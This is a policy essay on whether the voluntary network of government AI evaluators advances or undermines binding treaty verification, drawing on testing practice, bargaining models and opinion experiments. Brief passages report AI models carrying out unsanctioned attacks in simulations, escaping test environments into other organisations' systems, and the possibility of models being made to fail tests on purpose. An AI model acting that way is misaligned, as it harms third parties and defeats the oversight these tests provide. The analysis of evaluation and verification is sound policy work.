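# Do Voluntary Government AI Testing Networks Help or Hinder Binding Verification?

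## Voluntary evaluator networks and binding verification

A government evaluator is a state body that tests advanced AI models to find out what they can do, including what harm they could enable. Since November 2024, the evaluators of nine countries and the European Union have worked together in a voluntary network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members compare methods and run some tests together. None of them has a right to inspect another, and most can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Some people expect this arrangement to help bring about a treaty with real inspections, while others expect it to hinder one.

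Britain opened the first such body, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that the state should do this work because developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and because tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The United States followed in February 2024 with an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. That institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

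### How a test by consent works

Government testing of AI models in the US and Britain relies on agreements that developers can decline. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as memoranda without legal force that would give the government access to models before and after release. In May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that remained unreleased. British testing is also voluntary. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about making such tests mandatory, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) called them "voluntary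 collaboration" and said they had covered over 30 models.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2024, lists the access its evaluators need from a developer: a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the company has not trained to refuse dangerous requests; the ability to switch safeguards on and off; a way to train the model further on chosen tasks; and regular talks with the engineers who know it best. A company can decline some of these requests, and the evaluator then has to choose between a weaker test and no test. Access in the United States seems fairly generous, since NIST reports that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards.

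Before the model arrives, the testers do as much as they can, including settling the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report. They do this partly for rigour and partly because the release date may be close. Testing then runs in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend a week or two probing the model by hand. In the most serious cases, specialists spend several weeks red-teaming the model, trying to get harmful help from it. These cases sometimes also call for studies of whether people perform better on a stand-in task with the model than with an internet search. AISI described these tiers in 2024 as a goal it was working towards, so actual tests may have fallen short of it.

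AISI aims to report to the developer before a model's release, while the developer can still repair its safeguards. The developer decides whether to repair them and whether to release the model.

The British test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 is an example of what governments' AI testing makes public. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes one part of it, a simulated break-in with 32 steps across about 20 machines. The model starts with no passwords and has to steal them to move from one part of the network to the next. According to a later count from the AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, against a small, undefended network. Only one earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had completed any of AISI's simulated attacks in full.

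OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, has a section each on the American and British cyber evaluations. AISI published its own account about a week later, too late to inform anyone's view of whether the release should go ahead. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, linked to that account on 30 April and noted that the model was already generally available. By contrast, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public, and AISI published its findings six days later.

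AISI has never committed to publishing everything. techUK (2024), the British technology trade body, explained that the institute would release selected results, withhold proprietary and security-sensitive material, and keep its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It would not label any model "safe" or "unsafe" because, according to AISI's own 2024 account, the science is too young to certify anything.

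### The Network

Governments agreed in principle to link their evaluators at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, and they launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul agreement, but neither is a founding member of the Network.

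The mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued at its launch describes a "forum" for technical expertise with four areas of work: advancing research on risks and capabilities, building common practice in testing, developing shared ways of interpreting results, and bringing in countries at every level of development. Each of the four items opens with "We plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement is a weak form of soft law, a commitment without legal force. It gives no one the right to enter a laboratory, inspect a data centre or demand a model.

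The network's members met in San Diego in early December 2025 and replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement", "evaluation" and "science". In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers presented this as a renewed focus on the science of testing and announced that the UK would become Network Coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* described the coordinator's task for 2026 as turning shared lessons into more detailed guidance. The coordinator has no authority over other members.

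In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST credited CAISI with founding the Network and said that American participation aims in part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

China is not a member. The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and finished its first guidance document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China's absence matters for any treaty because Chinese developers are not far behind. In 2026 the AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download. On cyber tasks they did about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A treaty limited to the Network's members would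 leave Chinese developers out. However much power those members gave the Network, including China would require a negotiation that the Network has not begun.

### The four elements of binding verification

Binding verification means checking, under a legal obligation and with a right of access, whether a party has kept its commitments. Nuclear inspection is the familiar example, and it has four elements. The first is a legal obligation. States without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must keep nuclear material out of weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they do. The second is a right of access, so a state that turns inspectors away from a declared site breaks its obligation. The third is an independent finding, which the agency can reach without the state's agreement. The fourth is a consequence, since the agency's board can report a violation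 to the UN Security Council.

The Network places no binding obligations on its members. They have promised to cooperate on methods, but none has accepted, through the Network, a limit on its own AI development that the others could check.

It also scores zero on access. AISI depends on what developers choose to share. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

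Independent findings earn a partial score. The AI Security Institute (AISI) designs its own tests, writes its own scoring rules and keeps the details from the companies. It also publishes adverse findings. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But AISI relies on the developer for the model, its settings and the time to test it. These findings also all concern companies, and the Network issues none about its member states, which are the parties a treaty would bind.

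Voluntary networks impose no binding consequences. NIST credits its agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements". Bad publicity can also push a company to change, but a developer willing to tolerate it may carry on as before.

The EU is a partial exception. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act, and in 2024 the Centre for Future Generations found that the office was the only institute in the group with regulatory powers. Those powers come from the EU's own hard law, meaning legally binding commitments, and apply to companies on the European market. The Network did not create them and cannot extend them to its other nine members, and they would be of no use against a state.

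### Testing a model and checking a promise

A body that is skilled at testing models may still be far from ready to work as an inspectorate, because testing and inspection are meant to answer different questions.

Capability evaluation means testing what a model can do. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. The assessment gave both governments useful information about a Chinese product, but it did not verify whether China had kept a commitment, since there was none to check.

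Compliance checking starts from what a state has promised. A nuclear inspector at an enrichment plant measures the uranium and compares the amount with what the state has declared; if some is missing, the state may have diverted it. An AI treaty might similarly cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would then have to establish whether any of a state's data centres, declared or undeclared, had exceeded the cap, and they could not do that by questioning a finished model.

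The two jobs do overlap if a treaty forbids the release of models above some level of ability. A capability evaluation would then be one step in the compliance check, and AISI had already begun in 2024 to work out which abilities should count as thresholds. The inspector would still need to know that the model being tested is the model in use. This is a fairly minor worry when companies grant access voluntarily, and AISI has even considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the one the company will release. A party trying to cheat could easily exploit that arrangement. Small differences between versions can matter. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had previously solved, though it had the same name as the version AISI had tested before. AISI has also warned that someone might one day manipulate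 a model to fail particular tests on purpose.

The Network's skills would be useful for some treaties and nearly irrelevant to others, depending on what states eventually promise.

### What "help" and "hinder" mean

The Network helps if it makes binding verification more likely, earlier or stronger than it would be without the Network, and hinders if it does the opposite. Neither a good record of joint work nor the absence of a treaty is enough to show which effect it has.

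A fair assessment of the Network's effect compares today's world with one that lacks the Network but still has national evaluators and their bilateral work. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and they published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, two days before the Network's launch. Much of the available evidence bears on a broader comparison, with a world in which governments do no voluntary testing at all. An effect of national evaluators may or may not extend to the Network.

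Nobody can observe either of those worlds. What one can look for are traces in this one.

| Where to look | If the Network helps | If the Network hinders |
|---|---|---|
| National laws | Legislators write the evaluators' tests into statute | Ministers cite voluntary testing as a reason to put off a statute |
| Terms of access | Developers lose the option to refuse | The need for a developer's consent reappears in later laws |
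| Treaty talks | Negotiators take over the Network's methods and staff | Governments offer membership as a substitute for inspection |
| Public opinion | News of voluntary tests raises support for mandatory ones | The same news lowers it |
| Published results | Adverse findings lead to demands for legal powers | Evaluators soften findings to keep their access |

Most of these signs are weak evidence on their own. Where a government has a voluntary scheme, its failure to pass a binding AI law, or its later passage of one, might have happened without the scheme. Better evidence comes from comparing similar cases with and without a voluntary scheme, or from a decision-maker who cites the scheme as the reason for acting or waiting.

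Those who think the Network will help binding verification expect conversion, in which a voluntary scheme becomes mandatory. In their view, evaluators build the methods and trust now, and states add the legal duty later. Rebecca Finlay (2026) comes close to this view in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, where she urges governments to strengthen the Network's institutes, though she writes more about shared science than inspection. Those who think the Network will hinder binding verification fear displacement, in which a voluntary measure makes a mandatory one less likely, and entrenchment, in which early voluntary terms become norms that are hard to change with later rules. About 400 scientists declared voluntary commitments insufficient in October 2026, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026),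 but they were referring to AI companies' pledges, not the Network.

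## The arguments on each side and the models behind them

The hope that the Network will develop into a binding verification system rests on three premises. The first is that governments that test AI models together build trust, shared methods and a trained staff. The second is that a body verifying a treaty would need all of these. The third is that when states are ready to create such a body, it could take them over from the Network. The argument depends more on the third premise than on the first, but supporters have defended the first at length and written less about what would bring about the third.

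### The case that the Network prepares the ground

Just before the Network's first meeting, The Future Society (2024), in *Safer together*, recommended joint tests and staff exchanges so that the institutes could learn from each other. It also proposed mutual recognition, under which all the institutes would accept any one institute's evaluation of a model. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, saw little risk in sharing testing software, a common definition of an AI incident and lessons about setting up an institute. Governments would be more reluctant to share details of a model's architecture, or techniques for drawing out its full abilities, because a rival could use them to build stronger systems.

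Shared methods also matter for rules. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that governments had no agreed definition of a "frontier" model or a "secure" system. Its paper *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) compares agreed definitions to a measuring stick. With them, each country could set its own requirement, as countries do for cars and aircraft, and everyone would know how the requirements compared.

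The second premise is the easiest to accept. *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the main obstacle to an international slowdown is that no signatory could be confident the others were complying, so each would assume the worst and cheat too. But the skills the article calls for are mostly different from an evaluator's. For example, it proposes research on whether a data centre's electricity use reveals that someone is training a model there. Australia belongs to the Network, but its AI Safety Institute has no explicit mandate for verification, and the remit of its nuclear and chemical verification office doesn't cover AI. According to the article, nothing connects the two bodies. Membership of the Network has evidently not been enough to bring them together.

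Two proposals describe how a treaty body might grow out of the institutes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out five phases:

1. The institutes test the next generation of models.
2. The Network builds ways to share data and findings.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to agree on safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins, with checks as mild as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised.
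5. Auditors and inspectors start trial visits to data centres.

The link between the second phase and the later ones is fairly concrete. If the institutes agree on the steps of a good test for some ability and their governments write those steps into domestic rules, an international agency could apply them as a standard. Belfield compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

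Belfield expects governments to move from one phase to the next because the existing structures will create pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding. He also proposes a second agreement, under which a state could import advanced AI chips only if the new agency had certified its rules. That is a much stronger inducement, and it comes from control over the chip supply. A sceptic could accept all five phases as a sensible order of work and still doubt that the second helps bring about the fifth.

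In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) go further and propose a treaty that would put the network of institutes in charge. It would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The institutes would choose that threshold and test models during development. If they judged a risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues add that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

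Supporters of the networks cite the joint British and American tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 as proof that public bodies can audit models and share what they learn. The tests are good evidence that two governments can do the technical work together, but weak evidence that a treaty could be verified this way, because the developers had agreed to the tests, the governments were close allies, and neither country's testing institute had the power to order a pause.

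The same paper reviews ways of checking compliance, most of which fall outside an evaluator's work. Chip makers and cloud companies could report their sales and customers. Authorities could look for undeclared data centres with satellites and infrared imaging, or conduct challenge inspections like those the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The institutes could provide a treaty body's model audits, but other organisations would have to do the remaining checks.

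Other supporters make a weaker claim. In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that the scientists wanted an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and eventually to audit regulations in different jurisdictions. The *Consensus Statement* describes that body as a first mechanism for coordination and adds that states will later need to go further. The Network resembles the first part of this plan, but without a Chinese authority. The UK government similarly promised that its own institute would lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance" when it set the institute up.

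A 2026 commentary from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, is more modest still. Its author expects political agreement to be difficult and slow, and argues that technical cooperation "need not wait". That is a reason for governments to cooperate now, but not a reason to expect cooperation to bring agreement any closer.

### The case that it stands in the way

Sceptics have two separate worries: entrenchment of the terms on which evaluators work today, and displacement of the demand for anything stronger.

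The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, has criticised the terms of access for more than two years. Its *Safety first?*, published the week before the Seoul summit of May 2024, argued that the British approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. The group wanted new statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. It made the same complaint in a new report in July 2026. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the report credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found that it still relied on companies' cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action. The group called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. The lack of change over two years is consistent with the voluntary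 terms having become entrenched, but also with ministers not wanting a new law.

Comparing present practice with a treaty shows which terms matter. Scholefield and colleagues' proposal is useful for this comparison because they are sympathetic to the institutes.

| Term | Testing by consent | Scholefield and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Often close to release, on the developer's schedule | During development, at intervals the institutes approve |
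| Access | Whatever the developer agrees to | Access to the model's inner workings |
| Burden of proof | Evaluators look for signs of danger | The institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable |
| Response to a serious risk | The developer decides | States make sure that development pauses |

The burden of proof may be the hardest of these to change. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. An evaluator that has to prove danger will therefore seldom succeed. Developers used to that arrangement would have good reason to defend it in treaty talks.

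The need for companies' consent may also affect how evaluators behave. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to sign testing agreements if they knew that an institute would share the results more widely. Acting more like an inspectorate therefore endangers the access the Network depends on. Adan and colleagues also reported that some critics already thought the institutes too close to AI companies, and The Future Society wanted the Network to guard against industry capture. These concerns carry more weight because Adan and colleagues and The Future Society support the Network.

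Companies seem to like the arrangement. CSIS records that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter in October 2024 asking Congress to establish the American institute in law. An earlier letter from leading AI companies had praised it as a place to develop voluntary standards. Such a law would make the institute permanent without giving it any power to compel. The companies may have wanted good public testing for its own sake or preferred it to regulation, and their letters are consistent with either motive.

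The displacement worry came closest to wide news coverage in October 2026, with the scientists' open letter on AI containment. *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (dpa-AFX) reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. They wrote after AI models had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told Nichols (2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*) that the drafters had consulted people in AI and computer security. The signatories want an international body that would set standards for containing models and keep a record of failures, which developers would have to report.

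The broadcaster CNA notes that the letter followed a voluntary accord that six technology companies had signed at the White House. The scientists' complaint that such commitments are not enough is a weaker charge than displacement, because an insufficient measure can still be a useful start. The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism has the same limit. Both are good evidence that informed people want more than voluntary testing, but to show that voluntary testing prevents them from getting it, critics would need to explain how it does so.

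### How each side answers the other

Supporters can use the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that AISI lacks legal powers to support their own case. A regulator that could compel access to a model would still need people who knew how to test it, and AISI employs such people. On this view, the lack of legal powers is a reason to convert the existing institute by giving it those powers.

The Network's defenders have two replies to the fear that it will displace binding verification. If political agreement is as distant as the Atlantic Council's author thinks, there is little demand for binding verification now, so the Network can't weaken that demand much. The tests might also create demand. Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI today. Belfield answers that evaluations will supply independent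 evidence of how dangerous AI is. He may be too hopeful, because test results can be ambiguous. Righetti suggests starting with the evidence that would persuade a policymaker and designing tests to produce it, for instance a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

Sceptics reply that none of this requires voluntary testing. A government could train the same staff and develop the same methods under a statute, as the EU can with its AI Office. If the aim is to verify a treaty, it could also fund verification research directly, as the Lowy Institute's article recommends.

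They also argue that the Network builds trust among governments that mostly trusted one another already, while the hard case for a treaty is the United States and China. The Lowy Institute article concedes that even Australia, which has no leading AI company to protect, is too close an ally of the United States for both countries to trust it equally. Adan and colleagues recognized the problem in 2024 and suggested admitting individual Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers. Because China is not a member, the Network offers little evidence on whether joint testing builds trust between rivals.

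The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether voluntary testing reduces the political pressure that would otherwise have produced a law or a treaty. Economists studied that question in environmental policy long before anyone tested a language model.

### A bargain made under threat

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli published an influential model of such bargains in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator and a polluting company negotiate over how much pollution the company will cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a cut, and both sides have an estimate of how likely that is. The company accepts any voluntary cut whose certain cost is lower than the expected cost of a mandatory one.

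An invented example applies the model to AI testing. Suppose that access to a developer's models has a depth from 0 (none) to 10 (everything an inspector could want). Access of depth *d* puts a burden of *d*²/2 on the developer, so each further step adds more burden than the one before. The legislature has a 0.25 probability of imposing depth 10, which would be a burden of 50, so refusing a deal has an expected burden of 0.25 × 50 = 12.5. Depth 5 carries the same burden (5²/2 = 12.5), so the developer will accept any depth up to 5. Without a deal, the government can expect a depth of only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

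In this example, voluntary access can be twice as deep as the access the government could otherwise expect. This is because each further step burdens the developer more than the last, so a small chance of very deep access can be worse for it than the certainty of moderate access. If every step were equally burdensome, the developer would accept no more than 2.5 and the government would gain nothing. Even when the burden rises with each step, 5 is the most the developer would accept. The government would be better off with anything above 2.5, so a developer that bargains well might give little more than that.

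For any probability *p* of a mandate, the developer accepts a depth of up to 10√*p*, while the expected depth without a deal is 10*p*.

| Probability of a mandate | Deepest access the developer would accept | Expected depth without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In every row where a mandate is less than certain, the best available deal beats waiting. But the deal can turn out worse than waiting if the probability of a mandate would have risen after the two sides signed. Suppose they settled on depth 5 when the probability was 0.25, and the deal rules out a mandate because legislators now regard the matter as closed. Then a serious incident occurs that would have raised the probability to 0.6 without the deal. The government could have expected a depth of 6 instead of the 5 it has. At depth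 5, the deal yields less than no deal would have once that probability passes 0.5. If the developer had bargained the depth down to 3, the threshold would have been 0.3.

Reopening the deal would solve this, since a developer facing a 0.6 probability of a mandate would accept a depth of up to 7.7. The danger in this model is therefore a deal that nobody can revisit. An agreement that expires, or that leaves the legislature free to act, is much safer for the government but worth less to the developer. If a deal lowered the probability of a mandate from 0.25 to 0.10, the developer would accept a depth of at most about 4.1. If it left the probability at 0.25, a developer with no other motive would offer no access.

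That last result means that the developer in the model accepts voluntary testing in order to displace a law. Real developers also have other motives. Government testers have secret knowledge about weapons and cyber attacks that a company cannot get elsewhere, and a good result may help sell a product. The more these motives explain why companies grant access, the less reason there is to think that voluntary testing displaces a law.

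If the threat of a mandate instead fell to a probability of 0.04, the developer would accept a depth of only 2. The American testing agreements have no legal force, so a developer that had promised a depth of 5 could drop to 2 without breaking any law. The public could then be left without protection from the deal when the threat shrinks, and without a mandate when the threat grows if the deal blocks one.

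Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could be good or bad for the environment, depending partly on how strong the threat of mandatory rules was and who had the bargaining power. Their model fits national evaluators better than the Network, because a legislature can force a company to give access but nobody can force the United States or China into a treaty. In the model, a state that faces no threat has no reason to offer anything. Belfield's chip agreement would create such a threat, at least for states that have to import chips.

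### Keeping opponents from organising

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett focus on the people who lobby the legislature. In their model, companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Their opponents then decide whether to organise, which means finding supporters, raising money and learning how the law works. If they do organise, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a rule. Companies can therefore prevent a rule by cleaning up just enough that a campaign isn't worth the money and effort.

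In another invented example, each step of access is worth 10 to the public, and a campaign costing 25 would produce a law that requires depth 4. If developers offer nothing, the campaign is worth 40, so people organise. If developers volunteer depth 2, the campaign adds only two more steps, worth 20, which is less than it costs. Nobody organises, and access stays at depth 2 instead of reaching 4.

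Displacement has happened here, yet the public is better off. It has access worth 20 without a campaign, which would have left it with 40 − 25 = 15. If the developers had offered less than 1.5, people would have organised. Maxwell and his co-authors concluded more generally that self-regulation can prevent a law and still leave its opponents no worse off than a fight would have. They also studied American data on toxic emissions and found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by the membership of conservation groups, led companies to cut their emissions more. This is decent evidence that companies respond to pressure, but it does not establish that the cuts prevented new laws.

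This reassuring result depends on the public knowing how deep AISI's access is, which is hard for outsiders to judge because AISI publishes selectively. If people believe the depth is 2 when it is 1, they don't campaign, and they get a benefit of 10 instead of the 15 that a campaign would have brought. The people who might campaign in Washington or London also don't represent everyone an AI accident could harm. And a gain in overall welfare doesn't show that the Network makes binding verification more likely. In the example, the public gains even though the Network makes a law less likely.

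Incidents make a campaign look more worthwhile. The October 2026 letter shows that several hundred scientists were willing to organise soon after the White House accord, so the accord did not stop everyone from speaking out. But signing a letter takes almost no effort, and the model concerns people who have to sustain a long campaign. Survey experiments can more directly test the separate question of whether ordinary voters worry less when they hear of voluntary measures.

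### Soft law as a step and as a weapon

Legal scholars and political scientists have had a parallel argument about states. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), judged how hard a law is by how far it obliges states, how precise it is, and how much power it delegates to a third party to interpret and apply it. Soft law is weak on at least one of these. States often prefer it because it is quicker to negotiate, requires them to give up less sovereignty, and lets them learn about a problem before they commit. It can then be a step toward hard law.

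This is the best theoretical support for the Network, and it fits some of the facts. Governments are unsure what AI models can do and how to measure it, so a period of joint learning makes sense. However, Abbott and Snidal thought soft law was often worth having for its own sake, and they did not claim that it usually hardens. The Network has moved on only one of their three measures, precision, by finishing its first guidance document. Precision is probably the easiest of the three to increase, because a government can agree on how to run a test without giving up any control.

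Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack, in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), objected that scholars had mostly studied cases in which hard and soft law work together or substitute for each other. They argued that when powerful states disagree about who should gain from a rule, each side favours the forum that suits it and may use soft law to undermine hard law, or the reverse. Their main example was the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. An international commission, the Codex Alimentarius, issues voluntary food standards. Once the World Trade Organization's binding rules gave those standards weight in trade disputes, governments fought over them almost as if they were negotiating a treaty, and the Codex lost some of the flexibility that makes soft law useful.

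Something similar could happen in AI. In 2024 the EU AI Office was preparing codes of practice under the AI Act for the developers of the most advanced models, nearly all of which were American companies. CSIS advised the US government to value its membership in the Network alongside the AI Office, because the EU might draw on the Network's work when writing its rules. A supporter would call this conversion, because voluntary methods would become part of binding law. But a government outside the EU could also use the Network to weaken EU law by arguing for milder methods in technical meetings. The outcome would depend on what the American delegates asked for.

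States also have a growing choice of forums. According to Nichols, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and the release of models. Belfield notes that France's national AI commission had earlier recommended a world AI organisation with binding standards. A government that disliked either idea could argue that such work already happens in the Network.

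Abbott and Snidal's theory works best where states share a goal but lack knowledge, which is roughly the position of the Network's members when they compare tests. Shaffer and Pollack's works best where strong states want different things, as the United States and China would if they negotiated limits on AI. The Network may therefore be good preparation for common testing rules among allies but do little for a treaty between rivals. Past inspection schemes give some support to both theories, since some became binding and others never did.

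### Pressure times feasibility

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, puts the two arguments on one scale. Suppose the chance of a binding regime equals political pressure multiplied by technical feasibility. Pressure is the probability that enough governments want a binding regime to create one. Feasibility is the probability that inspectors could make the regime work if enough governments wanted it. If pressure is 0.4 and feasibility is 0.25 without the Network, the chance of a binding regime is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

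Now suppose that the Network doubles feasibility to 0.5 but lowers pressure, because voluntary testing makes some governments think they have done enough. If pressure falls to 0.3, the chance rises to 0.15 and the Network has helped. If pressure falls to 0.15, the chance drops to 0.075 and the Network has hindered. The turning point is a pressure of 0.2, so a network that doubles feasibility does harm only if it more than halves political pressure.

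Supporters can therefore admit to a good deal of displacement and still be right. They could also question the assumption that pressure must fall. If governments hold back from a treaty mainly because they could not verify it, as the Lowy Institute's article suggests, better verification methods would make them more eager for one. If feasibility were 0.5 and pressure rose to 0.5, the chance would be 0.25.

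The calculation favours them much less if the Network adds little to feasibility. For a treaty that requires tests before release, it is at least plausible that the Network would double feasibility. For a treaty that caps computing power, inspectors would mostly need to monitor chips and data centres, so the Network's experience might raise feasibility only from 0.25 to 0.275. A fall in pressure from 0.4 to 0.36 would cancel that gain.

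## Experiments on whether voluntary measures weaken support for mandatory ones

Researchers can test part of the displacement argument directly by telling a randomly chosen group about a voluntary measure and comparing its support for a mandatory one with that of people who heard nothing. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for AI testing, so the evidence comes almost entirely from environmental policy. In some of these experiments companies act voluntarily, in others a government tries a gentle measure first, and in others participants think about their own good deeds. Voluntary AI testing combines the first two, because a company agrees to let a state body test its model.

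### When companies regulate themselves

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) is the study closest to the case of AI developers. The researchers ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental rules. Participants rated their support for a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food, then read about a voluntary effort by companies and rated the rule again. According to a summary from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), the researchers varied how much the companies promised (containers with 30% or 70% recycled content) and how many of them took part (half or all).

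Fairly modest voluntary programmes lowered support for strict rules in all three groups. The number of companies that joined mattered more than how much they promised, and support fell most when the whole industry joined.

If opinion about AI works the same way, a developer gains more political protection when a rival also signs a testing agreement than when it opens its own models further. Voters could see that five companies have American agreements and conclude that the problem is being dealt with, even if the access is shallow. That would count against the reassuring version of the displacement model, in which people notice shallow access and campaign for more.

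When participants are asked the same question twice, they can guess that the new information is supposed to change their answer, and some will change it for that reason. That might exaggerate the overall drop in support, but it wouldn't easily explain why the number of companies mattered more than the size of their promise.

Other experiments on corporate action suggest the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. Dana and Nadler thought a company's announcement might reassure people that no law was needed or alert them to a problem that needed one. They found that announcements could increase support for a law, though the effect depended on the participant's politics. News that a government tests whether chatbots can help people make biological weapons could similarly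 alarm people who had never thought about the danger.

Private action can both strengthen and weaken support for climate measures. Kaitlin Raimi of the University of Michigan and her colleagues had Americans read about climate action by private companies or by government. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* (2021) reports that conservatives and moderates who read about companies came to see such action as feasible and effective, which made them more willing to support cuts in emissions. They also worried less about climate change, which made them less willing to support government policies. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

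These are close to feasibility and political pressure, the two quantities in the earlier calculation, and here they moved in opposite directions. But Raimi's comparison group read news about government regulation, so the result doesn't show how either group would differ from people who had read nothing.

### A gentle policy beside a strong one

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein give the most detailed figures in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). Their strong policy was a carbon tax, set at $40 per ton in most versions. Their gentle policy was a "nudge", a measure that steers people without limiting their choice. This nudge would require electricity companies to enrol each household in a renewable energy plan unless the household opted out.

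In the first experiments, participants imagined that they were policymakers. Some could choose only the tax or nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Fewer people in the second group chose the tax, even though they could have chosen both policies. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, and the researchers compared people who decided about the tax first with people who decided about the nudge first.

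| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 1B, mild description of the tax | 401 online participants | 72% | 63% |
| 1B, description stressing its cost | 399 online participants | 46% | 38% |
| 2 | 402 online participants | 45% | 26% |
| 3A | 409 online participants | 61% | 43% |
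| 3B | 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 4 | 379 online participants | 70% | 60% |

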